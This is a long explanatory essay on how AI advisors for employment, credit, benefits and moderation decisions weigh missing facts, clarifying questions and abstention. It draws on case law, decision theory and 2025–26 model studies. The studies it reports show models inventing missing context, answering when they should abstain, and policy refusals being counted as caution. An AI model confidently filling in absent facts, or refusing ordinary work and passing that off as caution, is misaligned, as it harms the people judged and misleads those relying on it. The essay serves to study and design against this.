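The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, protects users mostly after a removal. The platform must normally explain its decision by the time the restriction takes effect, including the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated tools and how the user can challenge the result. Platforms other than small companies must also accept free complaints for at least six months and may not decide them by automated means alone. Users can then take the dispute to a certified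 outside body. These rules don't require a platform to ask the user anything before it removes an individual post.

The act requires more of a platform before it suspends someone who frequently posts clearly illegal material. The platform must first warn them, then consider how many such items they posted, what share of their posts these made up, how serious they were and, if it can tell, what the user intended. A developer could use this almost unchanged as a list of material facts. Ten illegal posts out of twelve suggest an account that exists to break the law, while ten out of 40,000 may suggest a busy forum or a careless user. When platforms ban people under their own terms of service, the act requires them to be diligent, objective and proportionate but does not prescribe the same list, though a developer could reasonably use it there too.

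### Hearing someone before and after the decision

The safeguards in these procedures come at different points, and an advisor should not treat a right of appeal as a substitute for facts missing from the file.

| Procedure | Before the action | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *Loudermill* (protected US public employees) | Notice, the employer's evidence and a chance to reply | Full hearing under state law |
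| Acas Code (Great Britain) | Investigation, written notice and a meeting | Appeal |
| SB 947 (California, from July 2027) | Human corroboration if the employer relies primarily on the output | Written notice and, on request, a description of the employee's data |
| Regulation B (US credit) | Reasonable effort to complete the application | Reasons for a refusal |
| *Goldberg* (US welfare) | Hearing in person | Further review |
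| *Mathews* (US disability benefits) | Proposed decision with reasons and a chance to reply in writing | Full hearing and back payments |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Warning before suspending a repeat offender | Reasons, complaint and outside review |

A later hearing can reverse a decision without undoing all the harm. Donnelly got his job back but not the pay he had missed. People also have to know they can appeal, be able to afford the wait, and believe it is worth the trouble. If few people appeal, it may be only because the others gave up.

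The duty to give reasons can help even before a decision. The advisor can draft the explanation that the affected person would receive, then look for evidence for each sentence. A letter dismissing the clerk would have to state that nobody had approved her absence. Drafting it makes it easier to see that the manager only has evidence that no approval appears in the leave system.

### When acting first is justified

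Sometimes waiting for the missing fact would be dangerous. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court allowed city inspectors to seize and destroy poultry they considered putrid before giving the owner a hearing. The food might have made people ill before a hearing could take place, and the owner could sue for its value if the inspectors were wrong. The Court cited this case in *Loudermill* as an exception to the usual right to a prior hearing.

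An employee under suspicion rarely poses that kind of threat, and if one does, the employer usually has a milder option than dismissal. In *Loudermill*, the Court suggested suspension with pay for an employee whose presence creates a significant hazard. It saw no such hazard in either case. If Donnelly had driven buses, his eyesight would have been a good reason to take him off the road at once, but not to dismiss him before he could reply.

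Acas advises employers to consider suspension only if they reasonably believe it would protect the investigation, the business, other staff or the person under investigation. It recommends looking for an alternative first, and its examples match the measure to the risk. Someone under investigation for missing stock could stop handling stock, and someone suspected of taking money could lose access to the finance system. Other options include a different shift, a different site or work away from customers.

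The risk of losing evidence justifies even less interference. A manager who fears that an employee will delete records can copy the records and restrict access to them. If the security system overwrites footage after a week, the manager can save the footage without harming the employee. An advisor can recommend either step immediately without taking a view on whether the employee did anything wrong.

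In the other domains, too, the measure should deal with the particular danger:

- **Credit:** If a lender suspects that somebody has stolen the applicant's identity, it can hold the payout while it contacts the real person through details it already had. Ordinary doubts about income are not an emergency, because the lender has not yet handed over any money.
- **Benefits:** If new bank details look fraudulent, the agency can hold the next payment to that account and call the claimant on an old number. A suspicion that someone has moved abroad seldom justifies the same step. HMRC could afford to wait a month for an answer.
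- **Moderation:** A platform can hide a credible threat at once and keep a copy. Under the Digital Services Act, hosting services that suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. A permanent account ban can wait until someone has read the rest of the conversation.

Temporary measures can last too long. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), a state university in Pennsylvania had suspended a campus police officer without pay after his arrest on drug charges. The US Supreme Court accepted that the university could suspend him without hearing from him first, partly because the police had filed formal charges. But prosecutors dropped those charges within days, and the suspension continued for weeks before he could give his side. The Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the university had waited too long to hear from him.

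An advisor that recommends a temporary measure should state the danger, the missing fact, a date for review and any event that should end the measure sooner. It should also recommend continued pay where possible. Justice Thurgood Marshall observed in *Loudermill* that an employer who has to keep paying the employee has a reason to settle the matter quickly.

A requester who writes "this is urgent" has not established that there is an emergency. The manager who has shifts to fill tomorrow can arrange cover without deciding whether to dismiss the clerk.

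### The material facts in each domain

These lists draw on the procedures above and the gaps in the earlier cases. They are starting points, and each organisation would have to add the conditions in its own rules.

| Domain | What the case for action depends on | What could change the recommendation | How the person has been heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | The rule, whether it applies to this job, and evidence of each incident | Permission, illness, emergency, pregnancy or disability; earlier warnings; treatment of similar cases | Their answer to each allegation |
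| Credit | The items required for this loan, and whether the records belong to the applicant | Other income, errors in the credit report, disputed debts | Whether they know what is missing and have had time to send it |
| Benefits | The eligibility rule, the period in question, and whether the records measure what the rule requires | Return travel, timing of earnings, other evidence of eligibility; intent, if the agency alleges fraud | Whether the request reached them and they could answer it |
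| Moderation | The whole post and the exact rule | The thread, the relationship, quotation or satire, local and coded meanings; past violations | Their explanation, especially before a long suspension or ban |

The objection that fixed lists miss unusual cases is correct. A list written for Child Benefit in London might never mention the ferry or the Irish border, and an advisor that had completed the list could be more confident in a wrong answer than one without a list. The Supreme Court acknowledged a similar limit in *Mathews*, reasoning that procedures have to suit typical cases, not rare exceptions.

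Adding an item for every exception would make the list too long. Each extra item on HMRC's 73-question form gave eligible families another reason to give up. It is better to keep the list short and make some items conditional. For example, the advisor should ask about Dublin when a trip starts in Belfast, but not when it is a return flight through Heathrow.

The advisor should also be free to ask questions that aren't on the list, provided it can explain how the answer might change its recommendation. For example, it could ask whether an eyesight test for drivers applies to a mechanic, but not what the mechanic's hobbies are. When an organisation reverses a decision, it can add to the list by recording which fact led to the reversal and whether anyone could have asked for it earlier.

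The affected person is usually the best source for facts that nobody anticipated. Few officials listing possible explanations for a false answer on a job application would have included "believed that grand larceny was a misdemeanour". Loudermill could have told the board this if it had asked for his side before dismissing him. A short open question, such as "Is there anything else we should know?", lets people volunteer such facts without adding a page of questions for everyone. It will still miss people who never receive it or are afraid to answer, so a blank reply should not count as confirmation that the file is complete.

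## Whether a question is worth the delay

A list of material facts shows an advisor what a file lacks, but not whether the decision should wait. Finding a missing fact can take an hour or a month, and some facts are far more likely than others to change the outcome. Decision theorists weigh these considerations using the value of information, which is how much answering a question first would improve the expected result of a decision.

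In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer worked out the method for business problems such as whether to accept a batch of parts after testing a few. Ronald Howard applied it to a company bidding for a contract in *Information Value Theory* (1966). He asked how much the company should pay to learn its own costs, or its rivals' lowest bid, from a clairvoyant before naming a price.

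### The calculation

The method starts with losses. A correct decision has a loss of zero, and a wrong one has a loss equal to how much worse it turns out than the correct one would have. The calculation then has five steps:

1. For each possible action, multiply the loss in each situation by the probability of that situation, and add up the results. The lowest total is the expected loss of deciding now.
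2. Imagine one possible answer to the question. Update the probabilities and find the lowest expected loss again. Do this for every possible answer.
3. Average those losses, weighting each by the probability of its answer. This is the expected loss of asking first.
4. Subtract it from the expected loss of deciding now. The difference is the value of the information.
5. Subtract the cost of asking, including any harm from the delay. If the result is positive, ask.

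In symbols, let E[L(a)] be the expected loss of action *a*, E[L(a) | y] the expected loss of the same action after answer *y*, p(y) the probability of that answer, and *c* the cost of asking:

Net value = min E[L(a)] − Σ p(y) × min E[L(a) | y] − c

Each "min" means the lowest value across the available actions. The second is inside the sum because whoever decides can choose a different action after each answer. Without that freedom, the first two terms would cancel and the question would be worth nothing.

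Leaving aside the delay and expense of asking, the value of a question cannot be negative if the decision-maker updates the probabilities correctly and asking changes only what they know. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture notes, states the usual theorem that if evidence is free and might change the decision, waiting for it is strictly better. Both conditions can fail in real inquiries. Asking a suspected thief about missing stock may prompt the thief to hide it. HMRC treated unanswered letters as a sign that families had left the country. A decision-maker who misreads silence this way can make a worse decision than if they had never asked.

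### The clerk's leave record

Suppose that, based on the manager's file, there is a 0.8 chance that the warehouse clerk took the three days off without permission. Dismissing her if she had leave would do 100 units of harm, counting her lost income and reputation and the company's trouble in replacing her. Keeping her if she had no leave would do 30 units, counting further missed shifts and the effect on her colleagues. The numbers are invented, but they reflect a judgment that one wrongful dismissal is about as bad as three failures to dismiss a guilty clerk.

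Dismissing her now has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Keeping her has an expected loss of 0.8 × 30 = 24. If the manager has to choose immediately, dismissal is slightly better.

The manager could first have someone search the supervisor's messages and notes for a record of the clerk's leave. If she had leave, the search finds a record with probability 0.9. If she did not, it finds one with probability 0.05, perhaps because the supervisor wrote down the wrong week. If a record turns up, the chance of misconduct falls to 18% and the manager should keep her. If no record turns up, the chance of misconduct rises to 97% and the manager should dismiss her.

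| Did she have leave? | Result of the search | Probability | Decision | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Record | 0.18 | Keep | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No record | 0.02 | Dismiss | 100 | 2.0 |
| No | Record | 0.04 | Keep | 30 | 1.2 |
| No | No record | 0.76 | Dismiss | 0 | 0 |

The search reduces the expected loss from 20 to 3.2, a difference of 16.8. If each day of waiting adds 2 to the loss, counting both the clerk's uncertainty about her job and her colleagues' extra shifts, the search is worth doing as long as it takes no more than eight days.

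A search that always revealed the truth would reduce the expected loss to zero and be worth 20, so no inquiry into the clerk's leave can be worth more than that. Raiffa and Schlaifer used this limit to cap the size of the sample a business should test, and it also gives an advisor a reason to stop searching. After the first search, the remaining expected loss averages 3.2, so a second inquiry that itself adds a loss of 5 is very unlikely to be worthwhile. If the first search found nothing, a second could be worth at most about 2.6.

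The value of the search depends heavily on the starting probability:

| Chance of misconduct | Best choice now | Expected loss now | Expected loss after the search | Value of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Keep | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Keep | 15 | 5.75 | 9.25 |
| 0.80 | Dismiss | 20 | 3.2 | 16.8 |
| 0.90 | Dismiss | 10 | 2.35 | 7.65 |
| 0.99 | Dismiss | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The search is most valuable at about 0.77, where dismissing her and keeping her are equally good, and has no value below about 0.26 or above about 0.98. At 0.20, even if the search found nothing, there would be too much doubt to dismiss her. An advisor that still recommended the search would be making a needless deferral in her favour, and she would spend the week wondering whether she would keep her job.

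### When no answer would change the verdict

At the other end of the table, where the initial chance of misconduct is 99%, finding a leave record would reduce it only to 85%, and dismissal would still have the lower expected loss. The search can't change the recommendation, so it has no value under the formula, however short the delay. This result is harder to accept, because an advisor that followed the formula would recommend dismissing the clerk without looking for the record or asking her what happened.

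The 0.99 may be wrong, because it comes from a file that her accuser put together and may reflect little more than the absence of her side. The English judge Robert Megarry warned in *John v Rees* (1969) that the law is full of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not". If the chance of misconduct is really 0.9, the same search is worth 7.65. An overconfident advisor will therefore tend to skip the questions that would have corrected its estimate.

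The calculation can also miss the value of asking several questions together. Suppose there is a second, independent check that is as reliable as the first. At 0.99, neither check could change the verdict alone, so each has a value of zero, and an advisor that considers one question at a time will ask neither. But if both came back in the clerk's favour, the chance of misconduct would fall to about 23% and the manager should keep her. Together the checks are worth about 0.74, which is small but may outweigh the delay of sending two quick messages.

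Some people think the clerk should be heard even if the probability is right and nothing she says could change it. The US Supreme Court partly agreed in *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), which concerned two Chicago pupils suspended without a proper hearing. The Court held that they could sue over the missing hearing even if the suspensions were justified. If the suspensions were justified, though, they could recover no more than a dollar unless they proved that the lack of a hearing had itself harmed them. A developer can include this view in the formula by counting being heard as a benefit in its own right. The disagreement is then over how large that benefit is and whether any amount of delay can outweigh it.

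#### Evidential weight

The economist John Maynard Keynes suggested a further reason to keep asking. *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) separates how probable a conclusion is from the weight of the evidence for it, which is roughly how much relevant evidence there is. In one example, one urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and another holds them in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but there is more evidence for that figure with the first. Similarly, a 0.8 chance that the clerk is guilty could come from a hunch about people who miss three shifts, or from interviews with everyone involved.

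The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that this difference matters when deciding whether to hold someone responsible. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), he imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. Each spectator is slightly more likely than not to have sneaked in, yet it seems plainly unjust for a court to make one of them pay on that basis, because none of the evidence is about that person in particular. If 990 had sneaked in, the probability would be much higher, but there would still be no evidence about the individual.

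The value of information already reflects part of this concern. A hunch is easier to overturn than a conclusion drawn from interviews, so a new fact will usually change it more and be worth more. When nobody can find out anything else, the formula favors acting on the probability, but Cohen would still object to holding someone responsible for belonging to a group in which misconduct is common. An advisor can at least make this problem visible by reporting the evidence behind its estimate along with the estimate. A manager should worry more if that evidence is "most people with this pattern had no leave" than if it is "the supervisor says she never asked".

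A demand for more weight has no natural limit, however, and Keynes admitted he knew of no clear principle for when to stop gathering evidence. Delay also harms people. The clerk may be suspended and unable to look for other work, and if the allegation were harassment, the person who complained might have to keep working beside the accused. The legal scholar Dale Nance takes a middle position in *The Burdens of Proof* (2016). Nance treats whether the evidence is reasonably complete as a separate question from which side it favours, but holds that what counts as reasonable depends on the expense and other drawbacks of getting more.

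Where a procedure gives someone the right to answer, as the Acas Code does, the advisor should treat the hearing as a required step. When the case looks clear, it should keep the hearing short, with one message and a fixed deadline. It can decide whether to ask anything further by weighing the value of the question against the delay. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court weighed similar factors to decide how much of a hearing the law required.

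### Information gain

Some systems choose the questions whose answers would most reduce uncertainty, whether or not the decision would improve. This reduction is called information gain. Researchers usually measure uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely. At a 0.99 chance of misconduct, the search for a leave record would remove about 40% of the remaining entropy on average but would not improve the decision.

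Howard disliked measures of information that ignore consequences. He pointed out that in information theory, news that you lost all your money on the stock market is as informative as news that you're having whale steak for supper, if the two are equally probable. Asking where the clerk spent her three days could likewise produce a lot of information in this sense without affecting the recommendation.

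In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) use information gain to produce training examples of good clarifying questions. They give the same request to several language models, group the replies by meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups. If the models disagree enough, the researchers generate several questions and, for each one, simulate a user's answer and collect a new set of replies. They keep the question that reduces the disagreement most.

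In the clerk's case, this would measure uncertainty about the recommendation, which is closer to what matters than uncertainty about every detail of her absence. But it would ignore the stakes, since an even split between a spoken and a written warning would score the same as an even split between dismissing her and taking no action. And if the models all recommended dismissal because they had been given the same one-sided account, the entropy would be zero. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that models can agree on an answer while essential information is missing, so they use another model to check whether the request is complete and a further one to resolve any conflict between the two tests.

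*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for an AI to decide whether to ask a question. Its system, REVOIR, asks only when it expects the answer to improve the result by more than a set penalty for asking. A second version rewards information gain, meaning increased certainty. The paper shows that this is the same as the value of information when certainty is the only goal and there is no penalty for asking. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, using a small Llama model, REVOIR reached its best correctness score, 0.55 out of 1, with an average of 5.6 questions. The other version asked as many as nine and stayed below 0.54. REVOIR's main benefit was asking fewer questions, since it was only slightly more accurate.

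### Having a language model estimate the value

The clerk example used invented probabilities, but an advisor needs a source for them. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had the language model supply them while it was working, with no extra training. They give the model a list of possibilities, such as 15 diseases a patient might have, and it assigns a probability to each. It then proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, usually yes or no. For every question, it predicts how a patient with each disease would answer, and these predictions give the overall chance of a yes.

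The researchers measure how much an answer would help by adding it to the conversation as if the patient had already given it, then having the model estimate the probabilities again. They use these estimates to compute the value of each question and subtract a fixed penalty for asking it. The model asks the question with the highest net value and repeats the process. When no question's value exceeds the penalty, the model commits to an answer.

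They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both 2025 models, on four tasks:

- guessing which of 100 animals the user has in mind
- diagnosing a patient, using records of real conversations with doctors
- predicting which flight a user would prefer
- buying a product from a vague description

Dong and colleagues compared their method for deciding when to stop asking questions with four alternatives: asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when it was ready, and continuing until its stated confidence passed a threshold. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal. They report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though they had tuned only the alternatives.

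With GPT-4.1, the method scored 14.14 on the animal and medical tasks combined when each question carried a penalty of 0.01, while the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. Always asking the maximum number of questions scored slightly higher, at 14.40, but fell to 6.00 when the penalty was 0.05, while the method still scored 9.07. The method's advantage was that nobody had to find the right number of questions in advance. With Gemini, it raised the share of correct diagnoses to at least 50%, while no alternative exceeded 37%.

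The method did worse when the penalty for asking was high. In a further test with Gemini at a penalty of 0.20 per question, the best policy was never to ask, which scored zero. The method kept asking and scored −0.96. It also scored lower than a confidence threshold at a penalty of 0.10. The paper gives two different Gemini scores, 5.01 and 4.05, for the same tasks at a penalty of 0.05, so the exact margins are uncertain.

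GPT-4.1 also asked almost as many questions when the penalty for each one rose fivefold, from 0.01 to 0.05. The average fell only from 11.8 to 11.5 for animals and from 8.1 to 8.0 for diagnoses. An advisor with the same weakness might recommend a five-day inquiry almost as readily as a one-day one.

Other limits matter more for decisions about people. The model's probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, and guessing why a person missed work is probably more like guessing a disease. The researchers also supplied the list of possibilities, so the method would give no value to a question that could reveal an explanation missing from the list, such as Loudermill's.

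The same model estimates the probabilities, predicts the answers and judges their effect. If the manager's account leads it to rate the clerk as almost certainly guilty, it will probably also predict that a search would find nothing. A developer should therefore use these estimates to rank questions or add new ones, but not to drop a question about a fact that the organisation's own procedure requires.

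### Later work on open questions, corrections and timing

REVOIR removes one of these restrictions by having the model propose its own possibilities instead of choosing from a supplied list. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied about 50%, matching a system that always asked.

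Giving a model more time to think did not have the same effect. When the researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini without the explicit calculation at five levels of reasoning effort, it asked very few questions at the higher levels. They concluded that the models appeared to use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether they needed more information. A developer can't assume that a stronger reasoning model will notice the clerk's missing leave record by itself.

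REVOIR also takes account of whether somebody can correct a mistake afterwards. In one version of the factual questions, the user could reject a wrong answer and clarify what they meant. REVOIR then asked fewer questions in advance and needed less help from the user overall, because a correction was as useful as an answer and often took less effort. Asking fewer questions makes sense when the person who receives a wrong answer can immediately say so. But the clerk is not in the conversation, and she may have lost her job by the time she can correct the mistake. A developer who adapts such a system must make sure it does not treat the manager's silence as the clerk's acceptance.

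It still looks only one question ahead, so it could miss the two checks that help the clerk only when used together. The users in these tests were also language models.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer depends on when the model receives it. They removed a piece of information from the instructions for office, coding and other software tasks, then gave it to the model at a chosen point in its work. In one group of tasks, a task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. When the goal was unclear, the success rate was 40% without the missing information and 78% when the model received it a tenth of the way through. Providing the information 70% of the way through no longer helped.

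A missing data source was less urgent, and learning it halfway through still helped slightly. Models that learned it near the end succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 33% for models that never learned it, perhaps because the late information made them redo earlier work. On coding tasks, though, learning a missing rule 90% of the way through still raised the success rate from 56% to 68%. Some of these results are based on as few as five combinations of task and model.

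The corresponding risk in the clerk's case is that the manager commits to dismissing her before the advisor asks about leave. Once the manager has promised the clerk's shifts to somebody else or told the team she is leaving, a leave record still matters to the clerk but is harder to act on. If the advisor needs to ask about leave, it should ask before it drafts a dismissal letter.

### Whose losses count

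In the clerk example, a wrongful dismissal had a loss of 100 because that figure included the harm to the clerk. Suppose the company counts only its own losses and puts a wrongful dismissal at 5, for hiring and training a replacement. The expected loss from dismissing her now is then 1. Even if the search finds a leave record, dismissing her has a slightly lower expected loss than keeping her, so the search is worth nothing. The company could reach this result without misstating any fact or probability.

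Compensation may not correct for this. By April 2026, HMRC's compensation averaged about 23 pence per claimant it had cleared. If HMRC had counted only that cost, wrongly stopping a benefit would have seemed to cost almost nothing.

Leaving out a different group can produce the opposite mistake. If the company suspends the clerk without pay during the search and ignores the effect on her or on the colleagues who cover her shifts, it will underestimate the harm of a long inquiry.

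Raiffa and Schlaifer's method takes the decision-maker's own preferences as given and finds the choice that fits them, without specifying whose losses ought to count. That suits a business deciding how many parts to test, but when an advisor recommends an adverse action without asking questions, the requester saves time and somebody else bears most of the harm from a mistake. This problem rarely arises in research on clarifying questions, because the user who answers the question also benefits. In REVOIR's factual tests, for example, users determine how much their effort counts by saying how many words they are willing to read and write.

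The organisation should estimate the losses from each type of decision before reviewing individual cases, and include the affected person's losses. It could consult staff representatives or welfare groups, who are more likely to know what a month without income does to a family. An individual manager should not be able to lower the estimated loss from a wrongful dismissal during a case. No estimate should override the limits set by law and policy, such as a required hearing.

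Harms can be compared even if they start out in different units. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director choosing between an old drug and a new one with unpleasant side effects. The director decides how many more patients the new drug would have to cure to make up for the side effects, and can then measure both drugs in cured patients. An employer could similarly ask how many days of understaffing it would accept to avoid one wrongful dismissal. The answer is a judgment, and people will differ on it.

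People who disagree about how bad a wrongful dismissal would be often still have reason to check first. If the loss from a wrongful dismissal is 50, the best choice without more information is to dismiss the clerk, and the search is worth 7.8. If the loss is 200, the best choice is to keep her, and the search is worth 18.8. Two people who disagree about whether to dismiss her today could therefore agree to spend two days looking for the record. An advisor can repeat the calculation for a range of losses and recommend the search if it is worthwhile for all of them. If the result depends on the exact figure, the advisor should say so.

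HMRC's restarted checks allow a rough version of the same calculation. Paying a family with one child for four more weeks costs about £108. If half the families have left the country, and all the eligible ones reply in time, asking first is worthwhile as long as a wrongful suspension would harm an eligible family by more than £108. That seems very likely for a family that relies on the money for food or rent.

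### How an interim step changes the sum

A temporary measure during the inquiry can greatly reduce the harm of waiting. Suppose the search will take a week, and another unexplained absence during a busy period would be so disruptive that the expected harm of waiting is 18. The search is worth only 16.8, so the manager should dismiss the clerk now. But if a colleague can stand by for her shifts, and this reduces the expected harm to 3, the search has a net value of 13.8. The manager should then search before deciding, even though the evidence about the clerk hasn't changed.

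The interim measure can also do harm, as HMRC's suspensions did to eligible families, and the advisor should count that harm even if the requester calls the measure neutral. If suspending the clerk without pay would do 60 units of harm when she is innocent, and there is a 0.2 chance that she is, the suspension adds 12 units of expected harm. Suspending her on full pay would shift much of that harm to the company.

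A requester may argue that the dismissal can be reversed on appeal. This lowers the value of checking first, but usually by less than it seems. Suppose a successful appeal would undo half the harm, reducing the loss from 100 to 50. If every wrongly dismissed clerk appealed and won, the search would still be worth 7.8. If only one in five did, the average loss from a wrongful dismissal would be 90 and the search would be worth 15, not much less than the original 16.8. To count an appeal as a safeguard, the advisor needs to know how many people use it and how long they wait.

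## When to withhold a verdict

Sometimes nobody can supply the missing fact. The clerk's supervisor may have left the company, the company may have deleted his messages, and the clerk may not be answering her phone. In other cases the advisor can't tell whether the file lacks anything. The value-of-information calculation is little help here, because it applies to questions that somebody could answer. The advisor still has to choose between giving a verdict and abstaining.

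### Chow's threshold

The engineer C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970, for machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. Score a right answer 1, a wrong answer minus λ and an abstention 0. If an answer is right with probability *p*, answering earns on average:

p − λ(1 − p)

The expected score for answering is positive only if *p*, the probability of being right, is above λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 4, so that one mistake cancels four right answers, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. If λ is zero, the model always does better by guessing, and training with an ordinary answer key creates this incentive.

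An organisation can set a different penalty for each kind of mistake. If λ is 9 for wrongful dismissals and 1 for wrongly keeping someone, the advisor would recommend dismissing the clerk when the chance of misconduct is above 90%, recommend keeping the clerk when it is below 50%, and abstain in between.

Two numbers describe how such a rule performs. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A higher threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the risk too. Suppose an advisor could handle the same 100 files in three ways:

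| Files answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Score if λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 0 |
| 60 | 3 | 5% | 45 |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 20 |

The most cautious setting makes no mistakes, but it gives no advice on 80 files and scores less than half as much as the middle setting. A supplier could make the most cautious setting look like the best of the three by advertising only the error rate.

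Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that benchmarks should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. He also distinguishes abstaining for lack of evidence from refusing because a policy forbids the answer. An advisor that writes "I can't discuss personnel matters" has not assessed the clerk's file, so counting that reply as caution would give it too much credit.

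### Why a confident model can still be wrong about the file

Chow's rule requires the probability that the verdict is right. A model's stated confidence may be only the probability that it has read the text correctly. Suppose the model gives a 99% probability that three unapproved absences breach the policy, and that figure is accurate. If one in five clerks with a file like this turns out to have had leave, a finding of misconduct is right only about 79% of the time. With a threshold of 0.8, relying on the model's 99% would lead it to issue a finding that it should withhold.

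The advisor therefore needs to check separately whether the file contains each fact on the organisation's list. If any fact is missing, the advisor should withhold a verdict, even if its confidence is high.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested how often models notice that they should not answer. One of their examples is a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. The benchmark draws on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. It covers six situations:

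- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the model's information may be out of date
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the background lacks a key detail
- the user's intention is unclear

Questions with a missing detail are the closest match to the clerk's case. The researchers created such questions in mathematics and science by taking ordinary test problems and deleting everything before the final question. A second model judged whether each reply abstained, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

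Results for the 20 models ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions.

The 24% drop in abstention after reasoning training is an average over two pairs of models, each with an ordinary model and a version trained further to reason step by step. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, and the reasoning models often made up the missing background. When the researchers let one of these models reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems but abstained no more often, and on one dataset less often.

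The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. Searching the reasoning for such doubts to catch premature verdicts may produce false alarms. When Kirichenko and colleagues included the reasoning in their assessment, more of the apparent abstentions were on questions the model could have answered.

An instruction describing when not to answer helped, without causing many more needless abstentions. But the benchmark counts a caveat, a request for details and an "I don't know" equally as successes, so its scores do not show how often a model asked for the missing context.

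### Telling a model what a mistake costs

A developer could put the penalty for mistakes in the prompt. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked 4,326 factual questions and told the models how they would score mistakes and abstentions. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties equivalent to a λ of 3 or 9, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

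The researchers also had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With a λ of 1, this raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.46 to 0.55. On the usual test, which doesn't penalize errors, the same safeguard lowered its score from 0.71 to 0.61, so a company choosing an advisor by accuracy alone would reject the safer version.

Smaller models may respond to the wording of an instruction but ignore the threshold it states. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly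 less often at the higher threshold.

A model can abstain often without weighing the stakes at all. To check for this, a developer can give the advisor the same files at several thresholds. If it abstains on a file at 0.5, it should also abstain at 0.9. In Moon's tests, one version broke this rule on up to 40% of questions.

The alternative is to apply the threshold in software. Moon asked each model in a fresh conversation whether its own answer was correct, and adjusted the resulting probability using questions with known answers. The software released an answer only if the adjusted probability exceeded the threshold. Coverage fell as it should as the threshold rose, from 46% at 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The software method clearly outscored the instruction to abstain at 0.5, but there was no clear difference at 0.75.

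Training the model to follow thresholds was less reliable. One model, trained on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, though it should have answered more at the lower threshold. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but more than 90% after Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words". A manager in a hurry could easily type something similar. A second model did better after the same training, so the failure may be specific to the first. All these tests used short factual questions, and larger models may handle the instruction better.

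### Whether abstention carries over to new cases

A threshold that works on the cases used to set it may fail on others. When Moon adjusted the probabilities on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another at a threshold of 0.75, the models did worse than if they had never answered. When Moon swapped the two sets, the method remained cautious, and at a threshold of 0.5 it did better than the instruction to abstain.

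*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) compares two approaches to abstention using the open model Qwen3-14B. One uses reinforcement learning to teach the model itself when to answer. The other leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. Reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results from one training run to the next. The selector was tested on new questions from the dataset used in training, against a baseline that filtered answers by the original model's adjusted confidence. It raised coverage (the share of questions answered) from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk (the share of those answers that were wrong) from 23.0% to 14.5%.

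On a different dataset, the selector still improved on that filter on average but did worse than never answering. At a threshold of 0.85, where no more than 15% of the released answers should be wrong, 11.3% of the selector's answers were wrong on the familiar dataset and 33.8% were wrong on the new one.

Both datasets consisted of short factual questions in English. A dismissal over missing stock probably differs more from a dismissal over missed shifts than the two datasets differ from each other. An employer that has tested an advisor on attendance cases should not assume that the same threshold works for theft cases, or at a hospital.

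### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods set the threshold from past cases in a way that supports a mathematical guarantee. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one version. The developer runs the model on past cases with known answers and records its uncertainty score and whether it was right. To answer about 60% of cases, the developer sets the threshold so that 60% of the past cases score below it. The model then abstains on any new case that scores above the threshold.

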